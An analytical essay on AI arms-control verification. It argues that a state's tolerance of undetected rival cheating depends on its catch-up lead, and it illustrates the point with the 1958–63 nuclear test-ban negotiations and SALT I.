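# How the size of a state's AI lead affects its tolerance of rival cheating

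## The basic argument: how a lead absorbs undetected cheating

In an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), a state's tolerance of cheating is the largest or longest undetected violation by a rival that it can suffer and still protect what it values. The United States and China, the most likely parties to such an agreement, are not equally advanced in AI, and one argument holds that a state's tolerance depends on the gap between it and its rival. A state far ahead in computing power and model quality can miss violations up to the size of its lead, while a state roughly level with its rival, or behind it, cannot. Officials and scholars reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and much of the vocabulary comes from that period.

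### What an agreement would limit

Developers train advanced AI systems by running thousands of specialised chips for months in large data centres. The chips, data centres and electricity together are called compute. Because compute is bulky and expensive, most proposals for AI agreements start from it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples a cap on the number of operations in a training run, a ceiling on a model's score in a test of dangerous abilities, and a ban on releasing a model widely before testing how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives another example, a rule that training must stop once a model's skill at cyberattack reaches a set level. The most sweeping option is a pause, in which both states halt work on more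 capable systems and continue only with safety research.

A state could break such rules at its declared sites by lying to inspectors about what it trained there. It could also use undeclared compute, whether spare capacity in a known data centre, a hidden data centre, or chips scattered over many small sites. An AI programme hidden from inspectors is called a covert project. If the project aims to gain a lead before others can respond, its advance is called a breakout.

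Inspectors would miss some cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research on them advances substantially. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but their value depends on how many accomplices a covert project needs and how loyal they are.

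The nuclear record is better than this might suggest. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems of each type. But those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include violations that nobody discovered. Weaker earlier systems did fail. International inspectors who focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) stated that no agreement is 100 percent verifiable. A government deciding whether to sign therefore has to judge how much undetected cheating it could tolerate.

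### Gap, lag and catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause, distinguishes three similar-sounding ways to describe an AI lead. The capability gap is the difference in ability between two developers' best systems at one moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing.

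If a leader halts, the follower may need much longer than the calendar lag to catch up. In an invented example, the leader's ability is 100 points, the follower's is 88, and both gain 2 points a month. The capability gap is 12 points, and the calendar lag is six months because the leader was at 88 six months ago. Now the leader halts. Suppose 0.4 points of the follower's monthly gain came from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, which is the follower's gain from ideas, models and methods that the leader developed first. The follower slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, the follower is still almost 4 points behind after six months and gaining less than 1 point a month. It draws level only after about twelve months.

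The catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, copies nothing and has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. A headline that puts one country six months behind another therefore doesn't establish the catch-up time, which is what the argument about cheating depends on.

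### The inequality

Two delays run against the wronged state. The detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. The response delay is the time from discovery until the state's countermeasure takes effect: officials have to believe the evidence, agree on what to do, and then do it, for instance by restarting their own paused research. The leader is safe if

detection delay + response delay < catch-up time.

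The response window is the catch-up time minus the response delay. If someone finds the violation within that window, the leader resumes work while it is still ahead. Gan adds two conditions. If the agreed pause is due to end before the violation would be detected and the response completed, the leader is exposed only until the pause ends. And once the leader restarts, it is certain to keep its lead only if its research moves at least as fast as the follower's.

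The table shows three positions, using invented numbers. In each, inspectors need eight months to find a covert project, and the response takes two months.

| State | Rival's catch-up time | Response window | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, clearly ahead | 12 months | 10 months | The response takes effect in month 10, two months before the rival would draw level |
| Near-peer, barely ahead | 3 months | 1 month | The rival draws level in month 3, seven months before any response |
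| Laggard, clearly behind | None: the rival is already ahead | None | The gap widens for ten months |

The leader's catch-up time is four times the near-peer's, but its response window is ten times as long, because both states take two months to respond. If each state has overestimated its catch-up time by one month, the leader's window shrinks from ten months to nine, while the near-peer's one-month window disappears. A near-peer whose government needs three months to respond has no window, so it would respond too late even if it detected cheating instantly.

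When two states are exactly level, the catch-up time is zero, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan concludes that no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating in that position, unless a breakout is worthless until it produces a lead of a certain length. Whether monitoring can deter cheating then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive.

The same reasoning applies to the laggard. It has no lead to lose, but every month of secret work by the leader puts it further behind. If it cannot accept any widening of the gap, its tolerance is zero. But suppose it is a year behind and believes that its rival could dictate terms only with an eighteen-month lead. The rival would then need six months of secret progress, and with a two-month response delay, inspectors would have four months to detect it. The laggard's countermeasure is also weaker, because leaving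 the agreement and resuming its own research can slow the widening of the gap but does not reverse it.

A state with a comfortable lead cannot choose light inspection based on its own needs alone. Its rival also has to sign the agreement, and in Gan's model the party that needs more monitoring determines the level for both.

### The same argument in hidden compute

Negotiators may find it easier to argue about chips than months. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a covert project of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 12 months to catch the leader and 3 months to catch the near-peer, as in the table, and that the response comes 10 months after the cheating starts. If progress is proportional to compute, the rival must hide 120,000 H100-equivalents to catch the leader in that time, but only 30,000 to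 catch the near-peer. Each state can tolerate covert projects smaller than the one needed to catch it.

Progress is probably not proportional to compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so a project cut to a quarter of its size still runs at half speed. The leader's threshold then rises to 144,000 and the near-peer's falls to 9,000, so the leader can overlook sixteen times as much as the near-peer instead of four times. The near-peer would have to find sites close to the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues consider, which is thousands of chips used over several months.

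These calculations assume the same detection delay for covert projects of every size, which overstates how much a large one could achieve before it was found. A site with 144,000 chips uses more power and employs more people than one with 9,000, so inspectors would presumably find it sooner. This also helps the leader, because only projects large enough to be conspicuous threaten its lead.

### Significant violations

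Arms controllers call a violation significant if it is large enough to change the strategic balance when left unanswered. This idea let governments sign treaties they knew they could not police completely. According to Gan's summary, a 1989 US government paper on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then under negotiation with the Soviet Union, distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had made a similar distinction, using "monitoring" only for collecting data and "verification" for judging what the data mean and what to do about them.

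Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator of the 1980s, combined the three tasks in one definition. *FMCT Verification* (Ford 2009) quotes him as calling verification effective if the United States could notice any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. This definition expresses the inequality in words. Secretary of State James Baker later added that effective verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This matters for AI because a rival might prefer many small evasions to one large one.

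Ford's examples show how a cushion absorbs cheating. Writing when China had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, he judged that enough secret material for another 30 would not entirely upend the balance. For a state with no nuclear weapons, enough material for one or two is already significant, and in a world that had abolished them, cheating would become significant almost at once.

The START debate offers a fuller test because the treaty had known verification gaps. The treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads, but American intelligence could neither confirm nor refute Soviet figures for missiles in storage. In *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence conceded that the treaty was "not perfectly monitorable". The administration still called it effectively verifiable, partly because it thought Russia was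 neither able nor inclined to cheat on a scale that mattered. The committee wrote that the same gaps would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been a united and aggressive power.

One passage comes close to the argument about leads. The Joint Staff had "little military concern" about monitoring sea-launched cruise missiles, partly because the United States led in the technology. It also wanted to keep its own missiles free of limits, and the United States had found no verifiable restriction on them. A leader may accept weak inspection because its lead makes undetected cheating less dangerous, or because strict limits would stop it from using that lead, and the Joint Staff's answer contains both motives.

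*Verifying START*, published by the Arms Control Association, reasoned that only large-scale cheating would matter because both sides would keep large forces with which to retaliate. Most of the tolerance in START came from the size of those forces rather than from a lead, so two roughly equal powers could both miss some cheating without much danger. The AI argument relies instead on a state's lead over its rival, which makes near-equals look far more exposed than the nuclear powers were.

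Governments have also been reluctant to say how much cheating would be militarily significant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to tell the Senate committee how many hidden missiles would matter. The committee would have preferred a figure, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios for cheating. It had good reason, since a state that sets no threshold in advance can later choose one to fit whatever its inspectors can detect. The Senate also required a review of past treaties by military significance, but the executive branch never carried it out, according to Hafemeister (2005) in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traced the disagreement to doctrine. Officials who thought small changes in a large arsenal were meaningless accepted looser verification than those who saw value in even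 marginal superiority.

### What the argument assumes

A state can apply the inequality only if it knows how large its lead is. The leader estimates its rival's ability largely from what the rival reveals, so the estimate is least reliable when the rival is running a covert project, which is when the leader most needs it to be accurate.

The lead also has to last. In Gan's model, if both sides keep installing chips during a pause, the catch-up time falls by more than half in two years, even if nobody cheats and the capability gap stays fixed.

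The state must then have a response available and be willing to use it. Edward Ifft, writing for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, called effective response probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. With AI, the obvious response is to restart a race that the state had judged dangerous enough to stop.

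Last, the inequality assumes, as Gan acknowledges, that being overtaken is the loss the state fears. In his scenario, a follower that secretly passes the paused leader still reaches the final milestone second, because its research slows once it has nobody left to copy. A leader that cares only about finishing first could therefore tolerate more cheating than the inequality allows. A leader that fears an accident could tolerate less, because a covert project can lose control of its system and do damage while still well behind. Gan also treats the follower as a source of catastrophe, with safety knowledge that grows half as fast as the leader's.

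## The nuclear test ban: how many secret tests a state could afford to miss

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to verify it. Some underground explosions would go undetected under any inspection system that both sides might accept, so each government had to judge how many missed tests it could tolerate. The United States had the larger stockpile and more experience of underground testing, but secret tests might help the Soviet Union catch up in warhead design.

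### What seismology could distinguish

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test may leave only a tremor. Seismologists had to detect the tremor and then work out whether it came from an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the direction of the first movement at several stations can reveal the cause. In a small event, background noise hides that first movement, so the stations record a tremor that nobody can identify.

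Experts from both sides designed a monitoring system at Geneva in 1958 with little evidence to work from. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the American scientists generalised from a single underground explosion, Rainier. Data from later tests showed the experts had been too optimistic. By 1960 the United States wanted the treaty to cover only underground events of seismic magnitude 4.75 or above, with a temporary moratorium on smaller tests.

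A state could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called cavity decoupling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, describes the effect as real but its usefulness as uncertain. Its usefulness depended on the geology, on whether a state could dig the cavity and contain the explosion, and on what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all this would go well for the cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of being caught.

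The proposed remedy was a yearly quota of on-site inspections. Inspectors would visit the sites of unexplained tremors and look for signs of a test.

### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union made its first offer, three inspections a year, in July 1960. The United States wanted 20, and the new Kennedy administration kept that number in the draft treaty it presented in April 1961. Moscow withdrew its offer that November. In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the confusion to conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

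By February 1963, according to a chronology in TIME, Washington had lowered its demand to seven inspections. Officials discussed what seven could achieve at a White House meeting on 18 February. According to notes by John McCone, the director of the CIA, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, expected about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would make detection likely enough to rule out a significant test.

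The table gives a rough check on that judgement. It assumes that the secret tests are among the 60 events, that inspectors choose sites at random, and that a visit to a real test site always produces proof.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections | With 10 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 17% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% | 61% |
| 10 | 43% | 74% | 86% |

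Real inspectors would do better than chance by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but worse if a muffled explosion never appeared among the 60 events. In either case, the odds of catching a test rise gradually with the number of inspections, and there is no threshold at which verification becomes adequate. For a government that can tolerate one secret test but not ten, seven inspections are useful and three are rather weak. If it cannot tolerate even one, the original American demand for 20 would also have been inadequate, since 20 inspections give a 33 percent chance of catching a single test.

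The American disarmament agency took the more tolerant view. As McCone summarised its reasoning, inspectors would detect a series of tests, and anything less than a series would not be meaningful. McCone disagreed. He believed that the Soviet Union could run a series undetected by planning carefully and using several locations, and that the results would improve its weapons. Nobody at the meeting proposed a system that would catch every test. McCone's notes record estimates of how large a test might escape detection. One was 30 kilotons, about twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, while McNamara and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave figures of 10 or 20.

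### Why the state that was ahead wanted more inspections

Washington wanted more inspections than Moscow did, even though it was ahead and a lead might be expected to make a state more tolerant of cheating. This was mainly because the two countries differed so much in what they could learn without inspectors and in what they stood to lose by admitting them.

Wiesner had discussed both differences in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, before he joined the government. The Soviet Union had less need of inspectors because it could learn about the American military from technical journals, press leaks and even the *Congressional Record*. It also had more to fear from them. It faced stronger nuclear forces based close to its borders, and it protected itself partly by hiding the location and size of its military targets, which inspectors might discover. An inspection could therefore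 harm the weaker side more than a missed violation would.

Washington and the other Western powers also thought that weak verification would set a bad precedent for later nuclear agreements, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The number of inspections a state demands is therefore poor evidence of how much cheating it could survive.

The Soviet Union's attitude to the ban itself more clearly reflected its position as the trailing power. All three countries had observed a moratorium since 1958, and the Soviet Union ended it in 1961 by resuming tests. Its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, justified this by saying that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that Moscow could not let it keep the advantage. This was partly an excuse, but a state that is behind does have a reason to reject a freeze, even one it can verify perfectly.

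Private talks in January 1963 did not resolve the disagreement over inspections. Over ten meetings, described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and the two sides exchanged data on possible sites for automatic ones. In July Khrushchev told Western negotiators in Moscow that he would now allow no inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and it was signed on 5 August. Underground tests remained legal, so neither government had to decide how many secret ones it could tolerate.

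### How large forces absorb cheating

Strategists of the time had a general answer to the question the negotiators avoided. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that an agreement is less sensitive to cheating when it leaves both sides with large forces. The reasoning is easiest to follow with missiles. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* starts from the number of missiles that must survive a surprise attack for the victim to strike back hard enough to deter the attack.

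Suppose that number is 100, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. With a legal limit of 200 missiles each, an attacker that fires all 200 leaves the victim with 100 on average. With a limit of 400, the first 400 shots leave 200 missiles, and the attacker needs another 400 to reduce them to 100. With a limit of 800, it needs three rounds of 800 shots.

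| Legal missiles on each side | Missiles needed to cut the victim to 100 | Missiles the attacker must hide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

Under a ceiling of 200 missiles, any hidden missile cuts into the reserve the victim needs, but under a ceiling of 800, the cheater would have to build a secret force twice the size of its legal one to do so. Tolerance of cheating therefore grows much faster than the forces, even though neither side has a lead.

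Wiesner reached the same relationship by starting from inspection. He wrote that the smallest safe force depends on how many missiles a rival could hide without serious danger of detection. Lower ceilings on missiles therefore require better inspection, a relationship analysts call Wiesner's curve. In the table, a ceiling of 800 is safe even if inspectors would notice nothing smaller than a hidden force of 1,600. For a ceiling of 400 they must be able to notice 400 hidden missiles, and for 200 they must find every one.

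Wiesner's own example used 200 missiles on each side, in hardened underground sites. An attacker would need about 1,000 missiles to have a 90 percent chance of leaving the other side with no more than ten. It would have to hide 800 of them, and Wiesner thought that even modest inspection would reveal a build-up of that size. He believed that a handful of surviving missiles would deter Soviet leaders because they would not risk losing their major cities. Analysts who thought Moscow would accept far greater losses wanted 100 or 200 survivors, so whether a force of 200 missiles was enough depended on one's view of the Soviet leadership.

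Wiesner also warned that such calculations depend heavily on missile accuracy, which is hard to determine and changes over time. If the chance of a hit in the earlier example is 70 percent instead of 50, the number of missiles a cheater must hide falls from 1,600 to about 670 at the highest ceiling, and from 400 to about 95 at the middle one. At the lowest ceiling, the attacker's legal missiles alone are more than enough. Smaller forces leave less room for a mistaken estimate, and so does a short AI lead.

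The hardest case was complete nuclear disarmament. Estimates of how much nuclear material a country had already produced, if based on physical evidence alone, were uncertain by the equivalent of 50 to 500 large weapons. Since a state could hide weapons within that margin, Wiesner wanted each side to keep a small nuclear force until there was more confidence in the inspections.

The argument applies only partly to secret tests. Large, protected forces can make a somewhat better Soviet warhead unimportant, because the United States could still retaliate. They offer less protection if secret tests lead to something that threatens those forces, such as a way of disabling missiles or an effective defence against them. Wiesner recognised the danger from missile defences and wanted agreements to prohibit them if they looked feasible.

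### The lead in the Senate debate

The treaty that reached the Senate in August 1963 banned only tests that other countries had a good chance of detecting, so the senators argued less about secret tests than about how permitted tests, and a sudden return to banned ones, would affect the American lead.

McNamara argued for the treaty on the grounds that it would prolong the American lead. He testified that American nuclear forces were superior, although the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs. Confining tests to underground sites would slow Soviet progress, he argued, because underground tests were harder and more expensive and the United States had more experience with them.

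Opponents also argued from the need to stay ahead. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, told senators that the United States needed atmospheric tests to build missile defences. The Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee concluded that the treaty would bring serious military disadvantages. These critics worried that the Soviet Union had learned things from its large atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962 that the treaty would prevent the United States from learning. They were looking at particular areas in which the United States might already be behind, rather than comparing whole arsenals as McNamara did.

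The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States maintain a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, better detection, and readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly. Better detection would reveal cheating sooner, and readiness to test would allow a faster response. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests that August, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. The vote shows that a government can accept some risk to its lead when it remains free to keep working to maintain that lead, which is much easier than accepting the same risk during a complete halt.

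### The question reopened in 2012

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also prohibits underground tests, but it has not entered into force and the United States has not ratified it. About 300 stations now monitor for explosions and sample the air, as Baker describes. In *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a committee of the US National Academies examined which tests the stations could still miss.

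The committee took cavity decoupling seriously but thought it offered much less scope for evasion than officials had believed in 1963. Across most of the northern continents, a state testing in a well-made cavity would still have to keep its explosion below one kiloton to be confident of evading the international network. Russia and China were best able to do this because of their long experience of testing. But to develop kinds of strategic weapon outside that experience, they would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton, which the monitors would probably detect.

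Smaller secret tests could still help a country build simpler weapons for a regional war. The committee considered this a real danger, but not one that would force the United States to resume testing, because its past tests had already given it weapons at least as capable, or the knowledge to produce them. The committee saw a stronger case for new tests if the United States ever needed a type of weapon that nobody had tried before to respond to a rival's work, and the United States could then withdraw from the treaty.

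This resembles the argument that a state with a large lead can tolerate some cheating. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, so a rival running small secret ones would mostly learn what American designers already knew. But that conclusion depends on the technology being mature. A better warhead adds little to an arsenal that can already destroy any target, and the knowledge gained from old tests keeps most of its value. In a field that is still changing fast, a covert project may discover something the leader has never seen.

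A secret nuclear test also leaves more time to respond than a secret training run does. Wiesner pointed out that a new weapon becomes a serious threat only after its makers have developed it, tested it and produced it in quantity. A trained AI model needs no comparable production stage. Daley writes that inspectors have provided "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model.

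### Whether the tolerance came first

Daley regards both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. He draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who argues that technical evidence limits the plausible range and politicians choose within it.

The record mostly supports this. In 1960 American negotiators told Moscow that any quota must rest on scientific facts, not a political decision. In 1963 McNamara could defend a quota of anything from six to ten, and McCone's notes suggest that bargaining prospects mattered too. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviets would never go above five. No discovery in seismology would explain why the Soviet figure went from three to none, back to two or three, and then to none again.

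Some proposals were also meant to win over public opinion. In 1962 Kennedy considered backing a British plan with fewer inspections because he was fairly sure that Moscow would reject it and take the blame. Krass, in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, reports that one historian called this practice "onus-shifting". He adds that nobody can say precisely how much of the dispute over inspections was posturing, but that it rested on an honest disagreement.

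Scientific research did change the American position. A memorandum published by the Hoover Institution describes findings from Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting tests, as offering hope of a change in policy. Better detection helps to explain why Washington could accept fewer than 20 inspections, but not why it stopped at seven, because the chance of catching a cheater falls smoothly with each inspection given up.

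The American lead did not settle the question either. McNamara and McCone served the same president and saw much the same intelligence, yet one thought the United States could tolerate missing an isolated test and the other doubted it.

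## SALT I: accepting fewer missiles because of a lead in warheads

In 1972 the United States signed an agreement that allowed the Soviet Union almost 650 more long-range missiles than the United States. The test-ban debates had left it unclear how much a lead affects what a government will accept, but this time American officials defended the terms by directly citing their lead in warheads, bombers and accuracy. However, accepting unequal limits is different from accepting violations that they might never detect.

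The agreement came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty.

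### What the agreement froze

Launchers are the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but each could finish those under construction. Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but above a starting level it had to retire an older launcher for every new one. The figures below come from the Department of State's (1972) letter submitting the agreement to Nixon.

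| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| All launchers, before or after replacement | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The replacement rule kept each country's total the same whatever mix of land and submarine missiles it chose. To reach 710 submarine missiles, for example, the United States had to give up 54 old land-based missiles.

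The agreement also barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, such as the Soviet SS-9, and from enlarging any silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. Within those limits, each side could replace its missiles with better ones. The agreement did not limit warheads, accuracy or payload, and it did not cover bombers.

### What a launcher count missed

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and aims each at a different target, but a launcher count treats it the same as a missile with one warhead. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department summary, the United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967 and was instead fitting MIRVs to those it had. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year.

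The next table shows how much MIRVs could change the balance by counting the separate targets that each side's missiles could attack if both used all their permitted launchers. The American figures are based on the U.S. plan to put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles. The last row adds the CIA's projection that the Soviet Union would probably put twelve warheads on each of about 313 heavy missiles and three on each of about 1,100 lighter ones. It includes no Soviet MIRVs at sea.

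| | American targets | Soviet targets |
|---|---|---|
| One target per missile, as a launcher count implies | 1,710 | about 2,360 |
| American MIRV plans complete, no Soviet MIRVs | about 7,300 | about 2,360 |
| Soviet ICBMs also carry MIRVs, as projected for the early 1980s | about 7,300 | about 8,000 |

In the second row, the Soviet Union has 38 percent more missiles, but the United States can attack three times as many targets. By the third row, the United States has lost that advantage, although neither side has added a launcher.

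Bombers widened the American lead. The United States had about 450 B-52s to the Soviet Union's 190 or so heavy bombers, according to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. About 280 of the B-52s would each be able to carry up to 20 short-range missiles. American missile submarines were also quieter than Soviet ones and spent more of their time on station.

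Even so, people disagreed about the size of the lead. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1972), Senator Hubert Humphrey compared two projections for the five years of the freeze. One showed the United States with a clear advantage, while the other, based on testimony by Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed the two arsenals as almost identical. Humphrey thought the United States had enough weapons in either case.

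### What satellites could check

Under the agreement, each side would monitor the other without inspectors, using "national technical means", which meant satellites and other equipment that it operated itself. Both promised not to interfere with this equipment or deliberately hide things from it. This method suited a limit on launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, and silos could not be moved.

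American intelligence could also follow flight tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, CIA director James Schlesinger told Nixon in March 1973 that the Soviet Union was building two new types of silo and testing three new ICBMs, and that no test had yet involved MIRVs. But once a country has tested a missile with MIRVs, satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile of that type carries in its silo.

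According to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, the United States proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs because these were the easiest activities to verify. The Soviet Union instead wanted limits on production and deployment but refused the on-site inspections needed to check them. The United States also had another reason for its proposal, since a ban on testing would have left it as the only country with working MIRVs.

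Mobile land-based missiles posed a similar problem. The United States wanted to ban them because they were hard to verify (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), but it did not get a ban. It could only declare that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

### How officials defended the unequal numbers

Nixon and Kissinger presented the agreements to members of five congressional committees on 15 June 1972. According to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), Nixon said he was not asking them to accept his decision "on blind faith", and he left their questions to Kissinger.

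The briefing notes argued that Congress should compare the agreement with what would happen without one. The United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978, because it had no plans for more land-based missiles and its next submarine was years away. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones by 1977, while the agreement allowed 62. The freeze would halt part of the Soviet build-up while American work on MIRVs continued. The notes conceded that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway.

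At the March 1973 meeting, Kissinger said the United States had given the Soviet Union "quantitative advantages in return for our qualitative advantage". In CVCE's *Press Conference by Henry Kissinger (21 June 1973)* (1973), a transcript held by an archive of European history, he told reporters that America's extra warheads and aircraft compensated for the Soviet Union's extra missiles. He added that the United States was not going to build more missiles during those five years in any case.

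Only the first of Kissinger's reasons depends on a lead. A state with no lead might also accept a freeze at unequal numbers if it could not build more weapons before the freeze expired. The American lead in warheads made the terms easier to defend, but the United States would have found it hard to get better ones without a missile programme. Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviet Union had signed only because the United States was building missile defences, which it could offer to limit.

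The freeze's five-year term also mattered, because the United States needed its lead to last only that long. According to the briefing notes, a new submarine would be ready to deploy as the freeze expired, and a new bomber could follow around then. In a conversation published by the State Department, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that the American submarine programme seemed neatly timed to start just after any freeze ended. The United States also announced that it might have grounds to withdraw from the treaty on missile defences if the two sides reached no fuller agreement within five years.

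A critique from the time, archived by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), reports that the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs found the agreements acceptable only if the United States kept up its weapons research, funded the new bomber and submarine, and prepared for the agreements to collapse. The Joint Chiefs had set similar conditions for the test ban nine years earlier. Both times, they accepted limits that let the United States keep improving the weapons in which it led.

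### The critics and the Jackson amendment

Critics objected that the American advantage was temporary, while the Soviet one was written into the agreement. A side's warhead total is its number of launchers multiplied by the average number of warheads on each. The freeze kept the United States from matching the Soviet lead in launchers, but the Soviet Union could still catch up in warheads per launcher by copying MIRVs.

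Soviet ICBMs also had room for more warheads, because their total throw weight, the payload they could carry towards their targets, was four times that of American ICBMs. Schlesinger calculated that with American technology the Soviet Union could fit about 12,000 warheads on its existing number of ICBMs. He thought the Soviet Union was more likely to choose fewer, heavier warheads that could destroy American silos, as in the last row of the table.

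Several of Nixon's advisers saw the same difficulty. In the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, Secretary of State William Rogers said that if the Soviet Union kept its advantage in throw weight, the United States would "always have to be ahead in technology". William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, agreed that it essentially had to be. Vice President Spiro Agnew was less confident. He noted that officials always fell back on their belief in American technological superiority, and he wanted them to negotiate on the assumption that the Soviet Union would eventually catch up.

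Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who supported high defence spending, led the critics in Congress. He did not try to block the Interim Agreement, but in an amendment to the resolution approving it, he asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Congress adopted the amendment in September 1972. Under its terms, a lead in quality could justify unequal numbers for the agreement's five years, but not in a lasting treaty.

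Jackson had influence because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nixon let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the next round of talks, which the Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, describes as an unusual privilege. Kissinger's position was already close to Jackson's. In June 1973 Kissinger said that numbers acceptable in an interim agreement meant something different in a permanent one, where the forces as a whole should be "substantially equal".

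Nixon also wanted equal numbers to reassure American allies. He told his advisers that the existing disparities were not critical to Soviet leaders, who would not risk a nuclear attack, but that allies would be frightened if the United States appeared to be in second place. So a government may refuse an inequality that it considers militarily harmless if it would alarm allies.

### How the lead wore away

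In March 1973 Schlesinger estimated that the Soviet Union would need about two and a half years from its first MIRV test to begin deploying the weapons, and that it could have a large force of them by the early 1980s. He called the estimate conservative and thought the work would probably take longer. Kissinger believed the United States had perhaps a year and a half to negotiate controls. After that, he said, the Soviet Union would start testing and nobody could verify an agreement.

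That May, Nixon's instructions to his negotiators included a proposal to freeze MIRVs on land-based missiles. Under one version, the United States would have kept the 350 Minuteman missiles that already had MIRVs, and the Soviet Union would have had none. American officials thought verification would be relatively easy because the Soviet Union would not yet have tested MIRVs. The freeze was to be provisional and accompany the Interim Agreement, but it would have preserved the American lead while it lasted. The Soviet Union had refused to accept that kind of freeze on nuclear testing in 1961.

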